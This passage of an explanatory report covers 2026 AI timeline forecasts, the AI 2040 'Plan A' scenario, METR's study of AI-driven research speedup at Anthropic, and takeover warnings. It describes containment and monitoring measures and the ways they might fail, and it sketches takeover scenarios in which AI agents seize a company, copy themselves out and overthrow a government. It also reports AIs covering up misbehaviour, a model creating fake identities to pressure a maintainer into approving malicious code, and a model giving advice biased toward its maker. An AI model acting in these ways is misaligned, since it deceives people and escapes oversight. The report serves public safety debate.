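Kokotajlo also pointed to revenue, which had overtaken the scenario's predictions since the grading. Newman agreed that it was remarkably high for such a young technology, at about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together. But he thought it was low for models as capable as the benchmarks suggested, which fits his view that businesses find AI hard to put to use.

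Another reader argued that AI 2027 contains two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a huge leap afterwards. In this reader's view, the first coming true doesn't imply that the second will. The grades cover only the first story. Newman thought people who expect an explosion and people who doubt it would predict much the same events until AI became very powerful. Lifland expected useful evidence to appear before then, but worried that it would be too subtle to change many minds.

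### Why the forecasts moved earlier in April

On 2 April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reason was that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected, whereas most of the change in December had come from corrections to the model.

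METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, which showed a steeper trend. New models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also continued the fast growth that began in 2024. The forecasters had assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a judgment rather than a measurement. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the lower requirement would be met about six months sooner.

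Other evidence also supported earlier dates. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. If events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. Some company researchers whom the forecasters respected expected automated AI research even sooner, and stood by their predictions. The forecasters gave this only a little weight, since many other researchers disagreed. But they reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

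### Coding uplift and revenue

By summer, time horizons had become a less useful guide. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July that METR had basically stopped publishing scores because its tests had become too easy for the best models. Even with better tests, forecasters would have had to guess what time horizon an Automated Coder needs and how sharply the trend would curve upwards. On 16 August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the date.

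Their favourite was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track how far uplift exceeds 1 and assume that this excess doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

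The required uplift is easier to estimate than the required time horizon, but current uplift is still very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably an underestimate because programmers who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 in an April survey. Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay Kokotajlo's result by about a year.

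The growth rate came partly from the same Anthropic surveys, in which uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a twelvefold increase in the excess over 1. Kokotajlo thought employees probably exaggerated, but their exaggeration would have had to increase a lot to explain such a steep rise. He still chose a slower rate than the surveys implied, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

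The revenue method starts from a general index of AI ability. So far, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this relationship to guess a company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on other things, such as the share of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the forecasters expected this to slow and used a median of five to seven times a year.

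The dates changed little because the new methods gave much the same answers as time horizons:

| Forecaster | Automated Coder median, January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | none | none | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

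Lifland's median was now about where it had been in April 2025 for the Superhuman Coder, a slightly harder milestone. Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because the methods agreed. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The forecasters admitted that they might have subconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results first. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing his inputs for the full version.

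The group also changed its takeoff model to include the time a lab needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms. This delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves after seeing results from a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research. According to Halstead, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results on research tasks with checkable answers. This was direct evidence about a part of the model that had relied on comparisons with other skills.

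From August, the forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The earlier documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for things like government intervention, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. So if a law or treaty delays the Automated Coder, the new forecasts won't necessarily have been wrong.

A new grading in the August post put progress at 70–90% of AI 2027's pace. The story's account of early 2026, about the automation of coding, had held up well, but the forecasters had seen no sign of what it describes for the middle of the year, when China brings its AI companies together in a national effort and makes computing power a priority. In the story, that effort adds to the pressure on OpenBrain's committee not to pause. Still, Chinese models were only about four months behind by one measure, and the group thought the scenario's six-month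 gap was basically right.

### The default danger in AI 2040

Between the April and August updates, the AI Futures Project published its next big scenario, *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Kokotajlo and four co-authors. *AI 2040* says that AI 2027 had predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". This is a firmer claim than the original made, because AI 2027's slowdown ending leaves open whether the small committee that controls the superintelligence later gives up that power.

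Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably progress a bit faster in reality than in the story's opening years, in which AI hasn't automated coding by the end of 2028.

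The main danger is the same as in AI 2027. Companies race to automate their own research without an adequate plan for controlling what they build, and humans lose control as the AIs become superintelligent. Without government action, the loss of control would come around 2030. That is close to a new takeover date, but the authors chose 2030 because a story needs a concrete timeline, and it depends on their judgment about alignment as much as the old date did.

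AI 2040 no longer relies on a leading company choosing caution at the last moment, which is how humanity survives in AI 2027. In the new scenario, the winner of the race is unlikely to have much of a lead or to slow down on its own.

They also give much more weight to the danger that a few people will seize power. Even if a company aligned its AIs, one person or a tiny group might control the world's only superintelligences for some months. The AIs would offer these people options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. Solving alignment would not remove this danger and might make it worse, because obedient AIs would help whoever controlled them. The authors suspect that the heads of the leading AI companies understand this and carry on because each thinks a rival would be worse.

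Kokotajlo, who ranked concentration of power second only to loss of control, told 80,000 Hours that power could start to concentrate through something as subtle as biased advice. In a recent experiment, researchers asked Claude to compare a better-paid job with one the person cared about more. Claude recommended the better-paid job more often when that job was at Anthropic, Claude's maker, than when it was at OpenAI. The effect wasn't huge, but Kokotajlo thought a similar bias across millions of conversations could influence an election without anyone being able to prove it. Later, a superintelligence in command of a robot army could carry out a coup without needing soldiers to obey.

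### How Plan A would prevent an explosion and a takeover

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American election, and the new president has five options:

- Plan D is to let the companies race.
- Plan C uses up some of the American lead on modest safety rules.
- Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects to gain more time.
- Plan S stops the creation of new models altogether.
- Plan A is a deal with China that slows AI development and lets each side check on the other.

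An intelligence explosion needs a lot of computing power, so the deal begins with chips. Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to the project, explains the process in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can make sure that new ones go to approved customers. Most existing chips sit in data centres too big to hide, and sales records help to locate the rest. The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of them. They would move these chips to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect.

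The two governments would then limit AI ability and raise the limit gradually, at the same time and rate in both countries. Companies would publish the records of their training data centres, including the designs and methods they used, but customers' conversations would stay private. AI would still improve quickly in the early 2030s, and development would then pause in the middle of the decade at about the level of TED-AI. AIs that capable could do AI research themselves, so inspectors would also have to make sure nobody was secretly using them to build something much smarter.

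To prevent a takeover during the pause, Plan A relies first on containing the AIs, in case they are misaligned. Their data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying an AI out over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to humans. Without a race, companies would have less reason to adopt anything like the neuralese that hides Agent-4's thoughts in AI 2027, so monitors could keep reading the AIs' reasoning. Researchers would also create misaligned AIs under tight control to study how they behave.

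The contained AIs would spend years working on alignment. If they failed to solve it, the pause could continue indefinitely. Alexander accepts that these controls wouldn't hold a superintelligence, so the plan is to build one only after AIs are reliably aligned.

The deal also has to guard against its own collapse, because the computing power built up in the meantime would speed up a renewed race. Tom Davidson of Forethought compared this build-up to dry tinder. The plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could shut down or destroy the data centres its rival had built since the deal, either because they had a kill switch or because they were outside the rival's territory. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that destroying a data centre would be less likely to start a world war.

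The story ends with humans handing power to AI. Around 2040, once everyone is very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while humans still decide everyday policy. People agree to this, so it isn't a takeover in the usual sense, but they could still be wrong about the AIs. AI 2027 ends badly because officials make a similar mistake. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely supportive review, notes that the story's authors seem careful not to call the handover wise.

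### Could the deal happen?

The authors estimated a 5–20% chance that governments would adopt Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo, in an interview for Axios' *First look*, defended recommending the best policy even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen". The plan therefore did little to make him more hopeful. He told 80,000 Hours that people could probably solve alignment with enough time, but his overall view was "no, we are not going to solve these problems in time".

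A reader of the announcement thought the plan misjudged American politics because it assumes that by 2028 political leaders will believe in a race to superintelligence and connect AI with China, although most politicians see AI and China as separate issues. He also asked why a government that found AI companies so powerful and dangerous wouldn't simply nationalise them. Voters already dislike the companies, and the simplest promise tends to win elections. If he is right, a government worried about concentrated power might take over the companies and become more powerful itself.

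China might refuse too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collected dozens of responses, including the argument that China might accept equality in AI but would never sign a deal that kept the United States ahead. Alexander thought China would have good reason to agree because it is behind and a forced tie would be better than losing. These positions are compatible if the deal lets China catch up, but then the United States would have to give up its lead. Mowshowitz thought an agreement would be difficult, but he pointed out that many peace treaties had looked impossible until the parties signed them.

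The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn first thought that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. After thinking about it more, he decided that this was because the problem is hard, and that Plan A was the best plan available. Greenblatt, who co-wrote it, argued that not all of it has to work, because strong transparency and verification would help even if governments did the rest badly.

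### Could someone cheat?

According to Alexander, the authors calculate that if inspectors find 98.5% of the chips, a secret government project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is one reason they don't want the slowdown to last much longer.

In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team put the chance that a secret project would reach TED-AI undetected before 2040 at about 10%, and the chance that the deal would collapse or become much weaker by then at about 50%. By these estimates, cheating is a smaller danger than the deal openly falling apart. The figures are rough. *Additional research for Plan A* says that its authors had different intuitions about secret projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

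Better algorithms could also undermine inspections. If researchers found a way to train a dangerous AI on ordinary hardware, counting large data centres would no longer be enough, and the plan's openness would spread the discovery around the world. The authors hope to get most progress from more computing power instead of new algorithms, and they expect companies to invest less in discoveries they can't keep secret. This might slow the problem down, but inspectors would still find new algorithms much harder to track than chips.

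Another commenter doubted that any amount of regulation could control millions of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. Plan A depends on keeping billions of such AIs contained for years while they work on alignment.

### Is slowing down a good idea?

Some critics wanted to go further. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted it would work. He thought people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, and that the right answer was to stop. He hoped the attempt would frighten world leaders into adopting Plan S. The authors are sympathetic to Plan S but don't expect a complete halt to last or to win enough support. When a reader suggested dismantling the chip industry as well, a member of the team replied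 that this might be as good as Plan A or better, though a secret project could then gain a bigger advantage.

Others thought slowing down would do more harm than good. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about how to make a model like Claude Mythos safe, referring to a 2026 Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. He argued that alignment had improved alongside AI's abilities because customers want AI they can control. Larsen replied that Plan A would let AI advance quickly to the level of top experts and pause development only then. Tabarrok answered that the plan's first principle was still to buy time. His argument about customers is strongest for faults they can see. Kokotajlo is more worried about AIs that hide their faults until it is too late, and customers would have no reason to complain about faults they hadn't noticed.

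The technology writer Ramez Naam granted that the authors meant to prevent authoritarianism but called their proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He thought the restrictions on computing violated the spirit of constitutional protections for free speech and privacy. The authors think doing nothing also risks authoritarianism, because a few companies or officials could end up controlling all the most powerful AIs. They try to limit that risk by spreading AI among many companies and countries and letting the public see what values developers give it. Naam said that evidence of a fast takeoff and a risk of losing control would change his mind, but he thought diminishing returns made a software explosion unlikely.

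Much of the disagreement is over whether superintelligence is near. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote that he would oppose the plan if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to supporting it if he expected superintelligence by 2030. He was unsure which was true. He suggested that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. People who expect no crisis could agree to this because they wouldn't expect the warning signs to appear. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, because AI developers had already rushed past several supposed red lines with little hesitation.

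## November 2026: an intelligence explosion forecast for 2027 again

Less than three months after its August update, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier by a year or more. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that he shared the new forecast on X and wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

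The biggest reason for the change was a study of Anthropic that METR had published five days earlier. It suggested that AI was already speeding up AI research much more than the group's model had predicted.

### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from eleven weeks of work inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR interviewed some fifteen employees and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, the use of AI and benchmark scores, including scores for models Anthropic had never released. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out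 that METR didn't ask to try those models itself.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to 新智元, Anthropic's best scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times the earlier rate.

How firm this number is depends on what the analysts assume:

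| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR also based its overall judgment on other evidence from inside the company,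 and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgment.

The study covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable answers. AP (2026) left out this limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A model may improve at such tasks much faster than at deciding which research is worth doing.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

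METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, though, it guessed that AI accounted for most of the extra speed, "perhaps ≈80%". METR called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share.

According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR in an interview that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments were never run, but people now tried many more. 新智元 adds that some researchers gave an agent ten ideas at once to build and test. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Bot Mutiny reports that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff saw "signs of life". So people were still doing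 the research, with much more help than before, and AI 2027 describes a similar stage in early 2027, before its AIs replace the researchers.

In informal polls, staff said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. A large gain for each researcher is also compatible with a much smaller gain for the company, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only the public version.

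Her calculation has three steps. First, AI progress comes from training models with more computing power as well as from better software. If computing power provided a third to a half of earlier progress and kept growing at the same rate, software would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. She used a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it were uncertain. Second, research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labour. If the two matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so making research 2 to 3 times as fast requires labour to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Third, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

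That is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but it doesn't confirm METR's estimate, because the calculation starts from the doubled pace and works out the gain in labour needed to produce it. The match shows that a 12-fold gain in labour and a doubled pace of progress could both be true.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything in the study that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some of the measures behind AI's share of the speedup, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where they depended on redacted material.

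Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers can see the curve behind the 1.9, but for the 80% they mostly have to trust METR. They also have to trust its finding, reported by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, that there is no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. An intelligence explosion depends on that further acceleration.

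METR disclosed other reasons for caution. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

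The public had also got less information than METR before the redactions. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, and one of its leading indicators implied 1.97. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

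The factor of 2 matters because it is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company must judge whether progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and whether AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought the new study showed that Anthropic already had.

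### From 1.9 to 1.7

The AI Futures Project wanted to know how much AI alone had sped up progress. The pace had risen from 1 to 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7.

The inputs are so uncertain that the result could easily be quite different. Here is the same calculation with the ends of METR's range, and with AI causing only half of the increase:

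| Overall pace | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The top row would have surprised few people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs, which then do the same.) The bottom row would mean AI research was already further along than almost any outside forecaster had thought.

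To compare METR's figure of 1.7 with AI 2027, the group used its model to reproduce the scenario's rough trend. In that reconstruction, AI doesn't make overall progress 1.7 times as fast until about April 2027. METR's figure was for early November 2026, so the real speedup was about five months ahead of the scenario. In February, by contrast, AI research uplift had been the prediction furthest behind schedule.

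The five-month lead depends on how the group reconstructed the story. In the scenario, software accounts for about half of AI progress, and AI triples the speed of software research in January 2027. By simple arithmetic, that would double the overall pace of progress, which would put Anthropic at most about two months ahead. The group's date is probably later because, as 新智元 mentions, a better algorithm doesn't make an AI more capable until a company uses it to train a new model. Either way, the comparison covers only how much AI speeds up progress, not the story's political events or its AIs' goals.

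### When an AI could replace the researchers

Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of the SAR in several ways. Most of them extend a recent trend:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's reported gains in productivity keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic keeps automating its research tasks at the recent rate | late 2027 |
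| Each point on the capabilities index adds more and more uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of a software explosion | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without speeding up further, and estimates when AI will have the research taste an SAR requires. It gives two dates, July and September 2027. One comes from fixed parameters and the other from varying them, but the post's summary doesn't specify which is which. The faster recent pace is therefore enough to bring the milestone into 2027 without an intelligence explosion.

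Most of the other trends leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, which makes their dates too late. The method that uses staff's reported productivity may start from exaggerated numbers, which would make its date too early. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if a software explosion happens at all. Several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they share much of their evidence, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

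For the filtered model, the group kept the August version of its simulation and threw away every run that didn't match METR's estimate of the speedup from AI. In the remaining runs, the median date for an SAR was February 2027, three months after the post. This is earlier than the simple trends suggest because the model lets automation speed up further progress and because its AIs start with better research taste. In the median run, they already matched a median human researcher in September 2026.

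That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI couldn't yet do the most important parts of the work on its own. If real AIs had reached the same speedup mainly by coding and running experiments, they would have further to go than the AIs in these runs. The forecast also moves later when the group keeps only runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, because most runs that reach 1.7 in November were below 1.2 in May and grew faster. The group's final view, an SAR sometime in 2027, is more cautious than the February date.

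### Why the model missed it

Even with Kokotajlo's August parameters, the most aggressive set, the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026.

In August, Kokotajlo thought AI made software engineers about twice as productive. By Cotra's method, if all research labour had become twice as productive, software would have improved about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would have been only 20–30% faster. That is far below METR's figure, so either the August estimate was much too low, AI's help had grown enormously in three months, or METR's figure is too high.

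Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's parameters and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of the main problems they suspect is how the model treats coding by AIs that are close to the Automated Coder. That would fit the model's history, because in December the group sharply reduced the help it expected from AIs on the way to full coding automation, partly to correct a bug. The correction was justified, but the new values may have been too low if an AI that does nearly all of a lab's coding already speeds up research a great deal.

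In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had also expected too little. Only AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's results had surprised anyone, since Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x about six weeks earlier. He thought people who changed their minds in November should have done so months before.

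The miss could also mean that METR's measurement was wrong, since it was very uncertain and the August model gave such a result only a one-in-25 chance. A forecaster who still trusted the model would lean towards the lower end of METR's range, where the speedup is closer to the model's prediction. But the group had good reason not to trust the model that much. It had already moved its dates earlier twice in 2026 because AI had improved faster than expected.

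### Doubts about the acceleration

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from a slow start. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, so an ordinary pace afterwards would look fast. The public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress. If so, progress would return to that rate, and extending the steeper line to an SAR in 2027 would be a mistake. Mowshowitz thought the unreleased models ruled this out, because they continued the steeper trend.

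Progress has also sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a 90% acceleration in Epoch's index in April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. That speedup was nearly as large as the one METR measured. AI may still be the main cause of the 2026 speedup, but a steeper curve alone isn't enough to establish that, and the evidence METR used to identify the cause is mostly secret.

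Benchmarks may also show gains where companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports no acceleration on one of four measures, which gives models only five tries at submitting working code and no outside tools. This may be because recent training hadn't focused on working under such limits. METR also listed reasons the true acceleration could be lower than its estimate, and noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were close to saturation.

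None of this makes the change in forecasts unreasonable. A pace of 1.4 would be a substantial acceleration, and Lorica, who described the study's limits, still thought its central finding was significant. But an SAR in 2027 becomes much less likely if the lower figures are right. Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* and worried that some people had started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. He would still be surprised if nobody had built something close to an SAR by the end of 2028.

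### A call to pause, but no takeover date

The authors wrote that if an SAR was coming in 2027, it was "incredibly urgent" to pause AI development or slow it substantially. Ideally, the whole industry would pause first, and governments would then make an international agreement like the one in Plan A. They thought that companies were not on track to align an SAR, and that if a company used a misaligned one to build its successors, humanity would be in an extremely bad position, for the reasons AI 2027 gives in its story of Agent-4 and Agent-5. They also thought China could probably steal the method for training an SAR, and perhaps the model itself.

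They forecast dates and odds for the SAR and TED-AI but not for a takeover. As in December 2025, the warning about misalignment comes from the authors' judgment, not their model. The new forecast therefore restores the story's dates for automated research but adds no evidence for the extinction the story places in mid-2030.

Kokotajlo went further on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an interview with him and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel introduced him as someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that unless AI companies slowed down substantially, people would probably lose control within a couple of years, with "misaligned AIs running the show". He didn't think everyone would probably be dead by then.

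This rough estimate from a conversation is the closest he came to a new takeover date. If companies don't slow down, it puts the loss of control around the end of 2028, a year after the last plausible chance of human control in AI 2027. It does not cover extinction. Mowshowitz lists loss of control and extinction as separate events, along with the arrival of particular abilities and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. He considered it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity would pass that point in 2027.

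New evidence about alignment supported part of the story. METR warned in October that AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, as Agent-4 does. That month it described a three-week test at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents for misalignment. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but that METR hadn't verified this. Anthropic also said that, during a UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 had created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. This is evidence that AIs sometimes deceive people and that a company's monitoring could miss it, but not that any of these AIs was planning to take power.

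### Christiano's warning

In an interview on 16 November, Paul Christiano said there was now a severe risk "even over the next 6-12 months", and confirmed that he meant AIs taking over or disempowering humanity (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

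He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, whereas his 10% figure allows for the possibility that companies take precautions. Because the conditions differ, dividing the 10% by the one in three doesn't show that superintelligence would lead to a takeover 30% of the time. He thought the risk of a takeover within the year would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

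News reports added a longer-term figure. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his estimate for the next three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. The condition matters because someone who saw only "10%" and "50%" might think he expected the danger to grow fivefold whatever people did, when he was arguing that they should act to prevent it.

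His account of a takeover starts like AI 2027 and then moves much faster. As *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes it, a group of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of it and copies itself out. Billions of superhumanly capable copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the American government. In AI 2027, Agent-4 also begins inside its company, but it gains power more slowly, by winning people's trust.

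Kokotajlo's main argument against an early escape was that an escaped AI would have little computing power. That argument is weaker here because Christiano's AIs control the company, and perhaps its chips, before they leave. Christiano's scenario also doesn't require a robot economy before the AIs take power, so doubts about how fast factories can be built don't weaken it. It does require security to fail on a huge scale, and a government to lose to AIs that may have few ways to use physical force.

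Christiano wanted companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him saying they should "stop that right now". He feared that poor security would make it impossible to stop later. A company might notice that its AI was dangerous and want to delay using it, but China could steal it and carry on. Christiano didn't think any single current approach to alignment had a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence. Like Kokotajlo, he hoped that AIs would help find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

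### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He gave a 10–20% chance that better software alone would cause an intelligence explosion in the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. This would require AIs to keep finding better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data from the outside world. The gains would have to continue through many orders of magnitude before running out, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months. Erdil didn't think the evidence justified much confidence that this would happen.

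METR's study can't settle that disagreement. It suggests that AI has sped up research at one company, but the company was also adding computing power, and nobody knows how long software could keep improving without more. In the December 2025 model, the question was whether better research taste would make each doubling faster than the last, and in the median result it did not. A doubled pace is a reason to expect automated research sooner, but it is much weaker evidence about how far progress can go after that.

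Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it might come in 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate greatly afterwards, and AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing a lot of data to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly. Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, but argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models such as GPT-6 can't do all white-collar work because they still lack basic abilities to learn on the job. If automated researchers can't fix this quickly, an SAR could arrive well before TED-AI, and a takeover that depends on broad practical skill would be delayed.

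Erdil also thought it was too early to pause. But he and Kokotajlo agreed that even his lower odds were high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it might need a global treaty. They disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice. For 2027, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence, while Erdil predicted AIs that could beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
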